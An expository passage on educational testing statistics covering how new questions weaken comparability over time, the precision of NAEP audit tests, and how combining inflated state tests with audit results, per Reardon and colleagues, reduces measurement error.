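New questions make scores harder to compare over time, as METR found when it revised its tasks. School tests keep some questions from year to year to link the scales, but the link is imperfect. Using one earlier study, reardon and colleagues estimated the resulting error variance at 0.002 to 0.004 for a two-year change. That is a standard error of 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations, about as large as the average gap between state tests and NAEP.

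Audit tests take up teaching time, and they work only while nobody has much reason to prepare for them. Koretz suggests hiding audit questions inside the main test, which would at least make it hard for pupils to treat them differently. Audits that test only a sample of pupils are cheaper but less precise. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade. Since 2015, its estimates of two-year changes in state scores have had a reliability of only 0.38 and a typical error of 0.046 standard deviations. The true changes differ between states by only about 0.032 standard deviations, so assuming that every state changed by the average amount would be more accurate than using each state's own NAEP result.

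State tests are biased but far more precise than the audit test, because nearly every pupil takes them. Reardon and colleagues estimate that combining the two and correcting for the average bias can reduce the typical error to 0.022. An inflated test can therefore still help measure progress, as long as an audit test shows how large the inflation usually is.
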